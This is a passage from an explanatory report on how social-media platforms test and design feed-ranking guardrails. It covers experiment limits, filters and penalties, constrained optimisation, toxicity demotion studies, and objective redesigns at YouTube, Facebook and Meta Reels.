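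Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a practical weakness, because experimenters hesitate to add guardrails that need large samples. Crash rates and listening time are recorded automatically for every user, while a survey of bad experiences may need 11.4 million invitations. Teams that choose their own guardrails will tend to protect what is easy to measure. Rydberg says that Spotify's platform enforces some guardrails on every experiment and others on particular parts of the app, and a social platform would need to do the same for its survey guardrails. The rule also produces only a recommendation. Rydberg calls it "a judgment call" whether to reverse a change that improves its target but worsens a guardrail. An assessment of whether a platform's guardrails work should therefore cover how often managers overrode them, and why.

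Spotify reports that it rolls back 42 per cent of experiments after guardrails detect regressions, but its pages define the figure differently. *What is a Guardrail Metric?* and Rydberg's explanation both include experiments in which the success metric merely failed to improve. *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* instead takes the figure to mean that nearly half of the changes that improve their target also cause harm. Under the broader definition, 42 per cent cannot be the share of experiments in which a guardrail caught harm. Spotify also has a commercial reason to publicise the figure, because it sells its testing platform to other companies.

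Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports results from the parts of the company that run about 80 per cent of its experiments. About 12 per cent of these experiments find an improvement, and about 64 per cent give a reliable answer, which can be an improvement, a regression or a neutral result with enough data on every metric. More than a third therefore give no reliable answer, even though Spotify has 696 million users. Most of the guardrails Spotify describes concern crashes, revenue and use of other parts of the app. Its record shows that a large company can run this procedure routinely, but it is not evidence that the procedure keeps users from harm.

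### What a two-week test misses

Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who agreed that a short-run gain seldom turns into a long-run loss. At Netflix, for instance, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests.

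Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions they named. The effects of Facebook's removal of quality terms and YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos both reversed in this way. A Facebook test that sent people only relevant notifications reduced time spent at first but had increased it after a year. A short test is therefore least reliable for the kind of change a team repairing a feed is likely to make. The reassuring record is also selective, because companies stop obviously bad experiments early and seldom learn how those would have ended.

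Effects can also grow over time without changing direction. Participants said that when social media platforms change how they rank content, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, a two-week test measures about 28 per cent of it. Suppose that upsetting experiences grow at the same rate, and that a change will eventually raise them by 0.3 points. After two weeks, the rise would be only about 0.08 points. With 227,500 answers in each group, the change would pass a test with a 0.2-point margin roughly four times in ten. Survey answers may respond faster or slower than daily use, but a team that expects slow growth should wait longer or set a tighter margin for the short test.

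A test can also miss harm when users leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) describes changes that look good in the short run and neutral in the long run, but lose value because some users have left.

### Spillover and creators' responses

An A/B test assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other group, but on a social platform it usually does. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes how engagement from viewers with the new ranking changes a video's performance signals, which then changes who sees the video under the old ranking. Reposts spread the effect further. Suppose a full launch would raise upsetting experiences from 8 to 9 per cent. If leakage during the test leaves the groups at 8.3 and 8.8 per cent, the team measures a rise of 0.5 points,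 half the true increase. This kind of leakage makes a harmful change look safer than it is, and a larger sample does not correct it.

Creators' responses are even harder to see. If 1 per cent of viewers have the new ranking, a creator's total audience barely changes, so creators have little reason to make different videos. The test therefore measures the new ranking with the old supply of content, and creators start competing to produce what the ranking rewards only after the launch.

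A platform can randomise creators instead of viewers, but then creators in the two groups compete for the same viewers' time. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) describes this problem at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. If the test demotes sensational videos by half the creators, sensational videos by the other half can take their place. The difference between the groups then overstates the effect of a full launch.

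The thorough solution is to divide the platform into separate markets, where viewers in each group see only videos by creators in the same group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how this affects viewing and posting on a short-video platform run by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They kept the ranking the same and varied only how many creators each group of viewers could see. Cutting the share of creators visible to a group from 70 to 10 per cent reduced viewing time on new and little-known posts by 12.3 per cent and completed views by 19.0 per cent. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large. Creators in an isolated market with 10 per cent of viewers and 10 per cent of creators also posted 2.4 per cent less than creators with a wider audience, which supports the view that creators respond to the attention they get.

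Because both groups in a real test would be equally isolated, most of this loss would cancel out of the comparison. But the team would then learn how its change works in a feed with fewer good videos. That could matter for a guardrail, since a limit on harmful videos works better when there is something good to replace them with. Small markets distort the feed most, but large ones leave few viewers and creators for other tests. Shen and colleagues calculate that each group would need 47 per cent of all viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time on new posts within 5 per cent, so the company could run only one such test at a time.

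Where people mostly watch and follow others in the same language or region, a platform can assign whole clusters to one version or the other, so that reposts, gossip and most creators' audiences stay largely within one version. Assigning whole schools would also capture the collective effects that Lerman worries about, because classmates' feeds would change together. But people in a cluster resemble one another, so the test needs more answers. With 1,000 answers per cluster and a correlation of only 0.001 between answers in the same cluster, the required number doubles. The 0.2-point margin then needs about 455 clusters in each group, far more than there are countries or major languages.

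### Keeping a holdout

A holdout that lasts about a year can reveal slow effects and harm that accumulates over many launches. Because the rest of the platform serves as the comparison group, the holdout needs only about half as many answers as a test group, or 113,800 for the 0.2-point margin. But a holdout of 1 per cent of 100 million users, each asked once with 2 per cent answering, gives only 20,000 answers, enough for a margin of about 0.48 points. A platform can get closer to 0.2 by enlarging the holdout or surveying it several times.

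Sigerson and colleagues call long experiments irreplaceable but list drawbacks. Engineers have to keep the old version running, and users in the holdout go without improvements. A holdout also measures only the combined effect of a year's changes. To find out which of them caused the harm, the team needs separate long tests of the riskiest ones. At least seven platforms already run some tests of single features for three months or more.

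An ordinary holdout does not reveal how creators respond to a new ranking, because its users also watch the videos that creators have adapted to that ranking. If those videos are worse, both groups suffer and comparing them does not reveal the harm. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that Kwai, a short-video platform with more than 10 million creators, assigns viewers and creators together and measures creators' activity in a long-running combined experiment, because that activity changes too slowly for a single test. To measure harm in a similar way, a platform could withhold a change from whole language communities, including their creators, for a year. It would have too few communities to detect a rise of 0.2 points, but it might detect a large decline in the quality of creators' videos, which a holdout of scattered individuals cannot.

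## Building guardrails into the ranking

A launch guardrail applies only when a team wants to release a change. It doesn't test the existing ranking, so a feed that was harmful before the tests began can stay harmful even if every later change passes. A guardrail built into the ranking applies each time the system assembles a feed. It can respond to one person's viewing, which a comparison of group averages can't do, for example by withholding a tenth video about despair from someone who has already watched nine that night.

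A drawback of a built-in guardrail is that it relies on a model's predictions, because it has to score every candidate immediately, while a launch test can use real survey answers. A platform needs both, because it can only check whether the built-in guardrail works by using those answers.

### Filters, penalties and limits

The simplest designs adjust an existing ranking. Suppose a feed has four places and six candidate videos, and a classifier estimates the chance that each video is distressing. The last four columns of this invented example give each video's place in the feed.

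| Video | Ranking score | Chance it is distressing | No guardrail | Filter | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monologue about despair | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Sad song with captions | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Cooking | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Break-up story | 6 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Guitar lesson | 5 | 0 | – | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Football | 4 | 0 | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| Total score of the feed | | | 30 | 22 | 29 | 25 |

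A filter removes every candidate above a threshold, here 0.5, and the ranking fills the places from those that remain. The break-up story passes the filter and moves up because the filter removed two competing stories.

A penalty lowers a video's score but keeps the video eligible for the feed. Here the penalty is the chance of distress multiplied by 4, so the monologue falls from 9 to 5.4. The feed's score drops by only one point, but the feed still contains two distressing videos. For someone who has lingered on such videos before, the ranking might score all three distressing videos 3 points higher, which would put them in the top places despite the penalty. A fixed penalty therefore gives the least protection to people whose feeds are already full of the subject.

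Reranking under a constraint avoids this. Suppose the rule allows at most one video in four to have a chance of distress of 0.3 or more. The system works down the list by score and skips any video that would break the rule, so it takes the monologue, skips the song and takes the cooking video. The limit holds however high the distressing videos score. But the worst of them stays in first place, so the method suits harm that comes from repetition. For instructions on self-harm, where even one view is unacceptable, the platform needs a filter.

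*First, do no harm*, by Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), proposes a penalty that grows with the user's distress:

new score = predicted interest − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × comfort

The formula also replaces any negative result with zero. All the quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the basic setting for both weights is 0.2. A language model rated films for risk and comfort, giving the thriller *Copycat* 0.70 and 0.30 and *Toy Story* 0.05 and 0.85. If a user's predicted interest is 0.90 for *Copycat* and 0.75 for *Toy Story*, *Copycat* ranks first until the user's vulnerability passes about 0.63. In a simulation with film ratings, harmful films fell from 9.2 per cent of the top ten to none when vulnerability reached 0.56. The standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.162, and to 0.150 at full vulnerability. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call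 the decline slight, but at full vulnerability it is nearly a third. No real person in distress took part, and the method assumes that the platform already knows who is in crisis.

A filter also needs a threshold, and De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, set one from users' own feedback. The platform first chooses α, the share of unwanted videos it will tolerate. It then takes n users whose feedback it already holds and calculates, for each possible threshold, the average share of their recommended videos that they flagged. It picks the loosest threshold that satisfies:

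n/(n + 1) × average flagged share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The last term on the left is a safety margin for having seen only n users. If α is 1 per cent, the flagged share among those users can be at most 0.9 per cent when n is 999, and must be zero when n is 99. If new users resemble the earlier ones, their expected share of unwanted videos stays within α. The system fills the empty places with videos that the person has already watched and not flagged.

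The guarantee covers only the average user, so it cannot replace a limit on repetition. It also depends on people flagging what they don't want. In a month of 2022 data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, De Toni and colleagues found that even among the 7,601 users who had flagged anything, 60 per cent flagged at most one video in a thousand. About 8 per cent were shown a video they had already flagged. Filtering out the videos each person has already flagged would be an easy first step.

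### What a floor costs

In the one-dial feed, a sensational share of p gives 30 + 20p minutes of watch time and a value of 10 + 10p − 20p². Without a built-in guardrail, the platform sets p to 1 to maximise watch time.

Now suppose value must be at least 10. The largest p that allows this solves 10p − 20p² = 0, which gives p = 0.5, 40 minutes of watch time and a value of exactly 10. Value would have been 11.25 at p = 0.25, but every increase in p adds watch time, so the optimiser keeps raising p until value falls to 10. Users get no more value than they would from a feed without any sensational content, and they spend ten more minutes getting it. A platform should therefore set the floor at the value it wants users to have, not at the lowest value it would tolerate.

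A penalty can reach the same point. If the platform maximises watch time plus λ times value, the best p is where the slope of that sum is zero:

20 + λ(10 − 40p) = 0

With λ = 2, this again gives p = 0.5. The weight λ is also the rate at which watch time falls as value rises. At p = 0.5, a small increase in value reduces watch time by 2 minutes per point.

| Floor on value | Sensational share p | Watch time (minutes) | Weight λ that gives the same feed |
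|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 40 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 37.2 | 4.5 |
| 11.2 | 0.30 | 36 | 10 |
| 11.25 | 0.25 | 35 | No finite weight |

Raising the floor from 10 to 11 loses 2.8 minutes. Raising it by the last quarter of a point loses another 2.2 minutes, so the loss per point grows as value approaches its maximum. An executive who asks how much time a guardrail would lose therefore needs to specify the floor.

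Floors and weights stop being equivalent when the feed changes. Suppose creators get better at sensational videos, so that watch time becomes 30 + 40p. A platform that keeps λ at 2 now ends up at p = 0.75, where value is 6.25, so the same penalty protects users much less than it did. A platform with a floor of 10 stays at p = 0.5. The first platform would have to raise λ to 4 to get the same result.

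### Letting the weight adjust itself

Constrained reinforcement learning can adjust the weight as conditions change. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn the highest total reward over a series of choices. In a video app each choice is the next video, and the reward might be watch time over the coming days. The constraint is a floor or ceiling on some other total. The weight λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, enforces it as follows:

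1. Train the system to maximise watch time plus λ times value.
2. Measure the value that users get.
3. If value is below the floor, raise λ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Train again, and repeat until λ settles.

In the one-dial feed with a floor of 10, suppose λ starts at 0 and rises after each round by 0.1 for every point the value is below the floor. The first round gives p = 1 and a value of 0, so λ becomes 1. The second gives p = 0.75 and a value of 6.25, so λ becomes 1.375. The third gives a value of 8.6, and λ keeps rising towards 2. On a live platform, real users would see these early feeds, which fall short of the floor, so it is safer to start with a high λ and let it fall.

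Kuaishou has tested a method of this kind on its live service. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) make watch time the main goal and treat users' other responses as constraints. They found that the usual constrained methods worked badly for short videos, so they train in two stages. The first trains a separate policy (a rule for choosing videos) for each of the other responses. The second trains a policy for watch time that must stay close to the first-stage policies. In live tests, the method did better than the alternatives on both watch time and interactions.

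*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), an earlier paper from the same line of work, kept the multiplier fixed because, as a footnote explains, it was hard in practice to choose a level for the constraint. Fixing the multiplier removes step 3 and leaves a penalty, with no floor to enforce. The signals Kuaishou protected, such as shares, are also forms of engagement, so its tests show that a large platform can run the method, but not that the method has protected anyone from harm. To use it for that purpose, a platform would have to replace shares with something like survey answers and commit to a minimum level for them.

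A system that plans ahead can also account for an effect that a simple penalty misses. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users can find them elsewhere when they reject its suggestions. The platform maximises the chance of a click minus a penalty of λ times the chance of harm. If users' tastes never change, the most clickable feed is also the least harmful, because it keeps people from looking elsewhere. The penalty then makes no difference to the best ranking, whatever the value of λ.

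This reasoning fails once recommendations change people's tastes, since a harmless video that someone clicks on today may lead them towards harmful ones later. In a simulation based on film ratings, methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77 per cent better than the baselines. On a platform whose own catalogue contains harmful items, even a simple penalty changes the order, as in the first table, but it ignores how the feed affects people's later preferences.

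### Demoting hostile politics

The best-known field test of demotion took place on X without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 Americans used a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. The extension intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the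 intervention.

For the first three days, the extension left every feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others, and each of these groups had its own control group. Demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. Afterwards, participants in the demotion group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those shown extra hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Demotion also lowered reported anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 during the experiment, but neither effect showed up in the final survey.

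This is good evidence that demotion can change how people feel, because removing and adding the same kind of post had opposite effects. However, the experiment lasted only a week and covered desktop users whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent politics.

Reports differ on whether the cleaner feed made people use X less. The preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder, the published version reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. Both versions describe an experiment with 1,256 people, so the difference probably lies in the analysis. A platform should expect some drop in use, though perhaps a small one.

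Longer experiments have not settled the question. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months. One of their five rankings boosted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. According to the team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that ranking reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations, but the experiment was too small to detect differences between the five rankings. Across all five, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X. Users rated their experience slightly worse, and their well-being did not change. An eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers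 found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much.

YouTube is the older example of a platform demoting content itself. In 2019 it cut its recommendations of borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Hosseinmardi and colleagues later used counterfactual bots and found no pull towards the far right, but they had no measurements from before 2019, so they cannot show that the demotion was the reason.

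### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that randomly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The experiment ran for six weeks in the summer of 2022 with 742 users, according to *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), an account in ProMarket by one of the researchers. A draft from January 2023 classes 6.6 per cent of the content displayed as toxic. According to the paper's abstract, the filter reduced the time people spent and the number of advertisements they saw, and made what they wrote themselves less toxic. An accompanying survey experiment suggests that curiosity draws people's attention to toxic posts, and that people can engage more without being better off. This evidence suggests that filtering involves a trade-off between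 reducing toxicity and keeping engagement, much like the floor in the one-dial feed.

Hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health in one experiment, although making users feel better is an obvious reason to hide them. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and compared 664 people's symptoms of anxiety and depression with those they had reported beforehand. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group relative to the control groups. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so disruption of the feed does not explain the rise.

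The researchers think the harm most likely came through loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn from a friend's rude post what their friends are arguing about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds came mostly from ordinary users, and almost absent for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.

One working paper with 664 desktop users is not enough to settle the question. The effect is at least three times as large as the effects on well-being that platforms usually see from ranking changes, which is a reason to wait for a replication. Stray and colleagues, who shared the experimental infrastructure, found no change in well-being when they reordered posts. Still, the working paper undermines the assumption that removing unpleasant content must be good for the person who would have seen it. A platform that adds a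 filter should test it like any other launch and include loneliness among the guardrail metrics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning label on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than those from large accounts. They also stress that toxic content harms the people it targets.

### Mistakes and viewpoints

Even a fairly accurate classifier will demote many harmless posts when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then demotes about 29 posts, of which about 20 are harmless. Wrongly demoting a post does less harm than wrongly removing it, since people can still find it, but the author may never learn why so few people saw it. An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. If the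 classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts in standard English and 4 per cent in a dialect that was rare in its training data, speakers of that dialect lose reach by mistake four times as often. A platform should therefore have people check samples of demoted posts separately for each language and community.

Some apparent errors in toxicity filtering reflect disagreement among raters about what is toxic. The mental health experiment hid posts with a toxicity score above 0.33. The score predicts the fraction of raters who would call a post toxic, so the filter hid some posts that about two in three raters would not have called toxic. With a higher threshold, the filter would show those posts but also more posts that many people find abusive, and more accurate predictions would not settle which threshold is better.

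A rule that treats every post alike can still affect viewpoints unequally. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in how demotion affected Democratic and Republican readers, but that result doesn't cover the people whose posts are demoted. If supporters of one party write more hostile posts during a campaign, a consistent rule will demote more of their posts, and they will have a plausible complaint. The effect on what each reader sees is also hard to predict. Of the political posts that the toxicity filter hid and whose side could be identified, most came from the reader's own side, whereas Milli and colleagues' re-ranking mostly removed hostile posts from the other side. Anyone auditing a demotion rule should break down the demoted posts by the author's side and by the reader's side.

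The hardest objection is about who writes the rule. Few people would defend posts that call for political violence. But in an exploratory analysis, the features that predicted colder feelings towards the other party were partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of political facts. Many people would call opposition to bipartisan cooperation a legitimate political position, and they would dispute who gets to judge whether an evaluation of facts is biased. So the demotions that most reduce hostility between parties may be the ones a company has least authority to impose on its own.

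Letting users make some of the choices is part of the answer. In De Toni and colleagues' method, for instance, each user could set what share of unwanted videos to tolerate. This works for content that mainly bothers the person watching, but not for harassment, because the people who want to see it are not the ones it hurts. The platform has to set the limit on harassment itself, and it should publish the definition, the threshold and the measured error rates so that outsiders can challenge them.

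## Changing what the system optimises for

Filters, penalties and floors restrain a ranking that still maximises watch time, whereas objective redesign replaces that target. In the one-dial feed, a platform that could measure value might maximise value alone. It would then set the sensational share at p = 0.25, where users get 11.25 points of value and watch for 35 minutes. If the platform also wanted watch time, it could maximise watch time plus ten times value, which gives p = 0.30, 11.2 points of value and 36 minutes.

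That sum has the same form as the penalty in the previous section, but with a weight of 10 instead of 2. The heavier weight keeps value higher when creators improve their sensational videos. The change that cut value to 6.25 under a weight of 2 raises p only to 0.35 under a weight of 10 and leaves value at 11.05. A value target also gives teams a reason to keep improving the feed, whereas a floor of 10 gives them no reason to raise value to 11.

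Platforms cannot observe value directly, so every redesign uses a stand-in for it. Platforms and researchers have tried users' survey answers, the settings they choose, whether they keep coming back, and whether people who usually disagree approve of the same post.

### Where the objective has to change

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximise X" can refer to any of four levels in a company. The middle column below lists typical measures from their paper, and the right-hand column lists what might replace them in a redesign around survey answers.

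| Level | Typical measure | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue | Share of viewing that users call worth their time |
| Team goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in views, daily users and quality | Change in that share |
| Launch decision after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality | Change in survey answers |
| Ranking score | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Predicted survey answers |

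If a redesign changes only the ranking weights, product teams will undo it with later launches, because they are still judged by the old metrics. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge product teams as well as the ranking weights.

### Survey answers in the score

To rank by survey answers, a platform uses a model to predict each viewer's answer and adds the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. Jonathan Stray says in his interview with Hendrix that this sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting a click.

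Whether the new term changes the ranking depends on its weight. Suppose a system scores videos by predicted minutes watched plus w times the chance that the viewer would say in a survey that the video was worth their time. A provocative clip has 3.0 minutes and a chance of 0.3, and a repair tutorial has 2.2 minutes and a chance of 0.8. With w = 1, the clip ranks higher, by 3.3 to 3.0. With w = 2, the tutorial ranks higher, by 3.8 to 3.6. A company can truthfully say in both cases that it ranks by survey answers, although with w = 1 the answers did not change the order.

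### Choices in the score

Users can also tell the system what they want without waiting for a survey. In 2022 Facebook began adding "show more" and "show less" buttons to some posts. According to Tweakers' *Facebook-gebruikers krijgen keuze welke berichten ze meer of minder willen zien*, a tap temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and similar ones. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announces a feature that lets people describe in their own words what they want in Feed and Reels, and a language model adjusts the recommendations within the same session.

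The company still decides which requests to accept. When a reporter tried the earlier Instagram version, it rejected "posts from people I follow" as an interest and would not accept a request for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?*. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes a broader control. A model rates how strongly each post expresses each of a set of basic human values, such as tradition or achievement. The user gives each value a weight, and the ranking combines these weights with the ratings, so someone who wants more of one value has to accept less of another. The paper tested this in experiments with 141 and 250 people.

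Few people touch their settings, so a redesign that only adds new controls will leave most feeds unchanged. For this reason, *Safe by Default* (Szymielewicz, 2024) argues for changing the default settings, alongside features that encourage conscious choices.

### Retention in the score

A single video rarely determines whether someone still uses a service a year later, so platforms usually optimise for long-term retention indirectly, by looking for the weights on likes, comments, watch time and other signals that best keep people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find these weights. Experiments would have to be large and long, and a platform can test only a few of the possible combinations. Historical data covers far more combinations but is misleading, because people who write long comments might have returned anyway.

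Workshop participants agreed, as a rule of thumb, that actions that take effort or show intent deserve more weight. Their examples included favouring long comments over short ones and reposts with text over those without, as well as giving weight to bookmarking a post or following its author. An angry rebuttal takes effort too, so the rule works better for bookmarks than for replies. Meta's survey question about whether people expect to return is a quicker way to pursue the same target.

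### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking, or bridging, favours posts that people from opposed groups both approve of. The table uses invented figures for a platform where 60 per cent of users belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. It compares ranking by overall approval with ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which is one simple way to build a bridging score.

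| Post | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at B's leader | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.52 (first) | 0.10 (third) |
| Guide to new bus routes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 (second) | 0.45 (first) |
| Report that police mistreat members of B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.43 (third) | 0.15 (second) |

Bridging is attractive because it moves the insult from first to last without anyone having to define an insult. But the report in the last row, which may be accurate and important, scores almost as low as the insult because each pleases only one side. A platform that relied on bridging alone would give a low rank to true complaints that a majority doesn't want to hear.

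The evidence that content approved of across groups tends to be of higher quality is encouraging but comes largely from companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience were much better than those with a one-sided audience. Twitter used the same principle for what are now called Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. The company's researchers found that notes supported by both sides of a dispute were more helpful and better at correcting false claims.

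### YouTube's three targets

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. A misleading title or thumbnail attracts clicks as easily as an honest one, and a click counts the same even if the viewer leaves after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues, citing his account, report that retention rose in the long run.

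The company also changed the broader goals that the ranking served. In 2012 it set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. Watch time was also a flawed measure, as clicks had been. It did not distinguish an hour someone was glad of from an hour they regretted, and a long video could score higher than a good short one.

YouTube surveyed some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". A 2019 YouTube paper describes a neural network that predicts both survey answers and engagement, and uses both predictions to rank videos. By 2023 YouTube was also asking people what was wrong with their homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics.

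The surveys supplemented watch time rather than replacing it, so outsiders cannot tell how far they changed the feed. The company itself has publicly claimed that the move to watch time brought a short-term loss and a long-term gain, but for the move to surveys, Cunningham and colleagues could cite descriptions of the method and no public result on retention.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

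In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing of articles and videos. He said that research linked well-being to contact with people we care about, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. On its face, the company was redesigning the feed's objective at the highest level and was prepared to lose some engagement.

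The Wall Street Journal described the formula in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Every term still measured a form of engagement. According to the documents, the change also had a more practical motive, since comments and original posts had been declining in 2017.

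According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers later warned that publishers and political parties had turned towards outrage because it drew comments, with unhealthy side effects on politics and news. One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80 per cent. Ravi Iyer, the former Meta employee, tells Hendrix that many publishers complained to the company that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

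Users noticed little benefit from the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a 2018 comparison with a holdout, it raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. Even in large samples, it had a barely significant effect or none on whether people found the feed relevant or saw the people who mattered to them, and well-being did not change.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some countries for decades before the company existed. An executive added that people will exploit any optimisation in some way. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as such, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for being more negative. That could be true even though the divisions are older than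 Facebook. The researchers' evidence was largely what publishers and parties told them, and an ordinary holdout could not have settled the matter because it misses creators' responses.

The company's later changes suggest that it accepted part of the criticism. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In 2021 it removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) announced further surveys, on the grounds that survey answers give a fuller picture of what people value than immediate reactions to posts do. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop also used modified rankings for politics and health.

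### Reels ranked by interest surveys

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes Meta's newest published redesign, which concerns short videos. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The final ranking formula modestly boosts videos with high predicted values and demotes those with low ones. Meta also uses the predictions when selecting candidates for ranking, to find more videos of the kind people say they like.

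The new model was 71.5 per cent accurate, compared with 59.5 per cent for the rules it replaced. Meta's other figures imply that only about 39 per cent of surveyed videos counted as a match, so calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, more often than the old rules were. Even with the new model, more than a third of the videos it classes as matches are not matches according to viewers.

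In Meta's A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, retention improved, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta was reporting on its own product, and it gives neither the length of the test nor margins of error. The figures are still good evidence that a platform can use survey answers in its ranking at large scale and improve the ratings users give.

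Survey answers about whether a video matches a user's interests are less useful for measuring harm. A teenager with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that a diet video matches her interests "a great deal". The small model also takes the main model's engagement predictions as inputs, so when those predictions are the same for a welcome video and a regretted one, it can distinguish them only by its added features. A team that wants to reduce regret should ask users about regret.

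### Feeds built from what people ask for

Two independent studies show that people want something different from what their habits have given them, and that finding out what they want takes some effort. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. They prompted some of them to review the news pages they followed, using a simple tool inside the platform. People changed their selections a great deal, even when they received no new information about the outlets. The list of accounts a user follows, which a ranking system treats as evidence of interest, may therefore partly reflect old decisions that the user never revisited.

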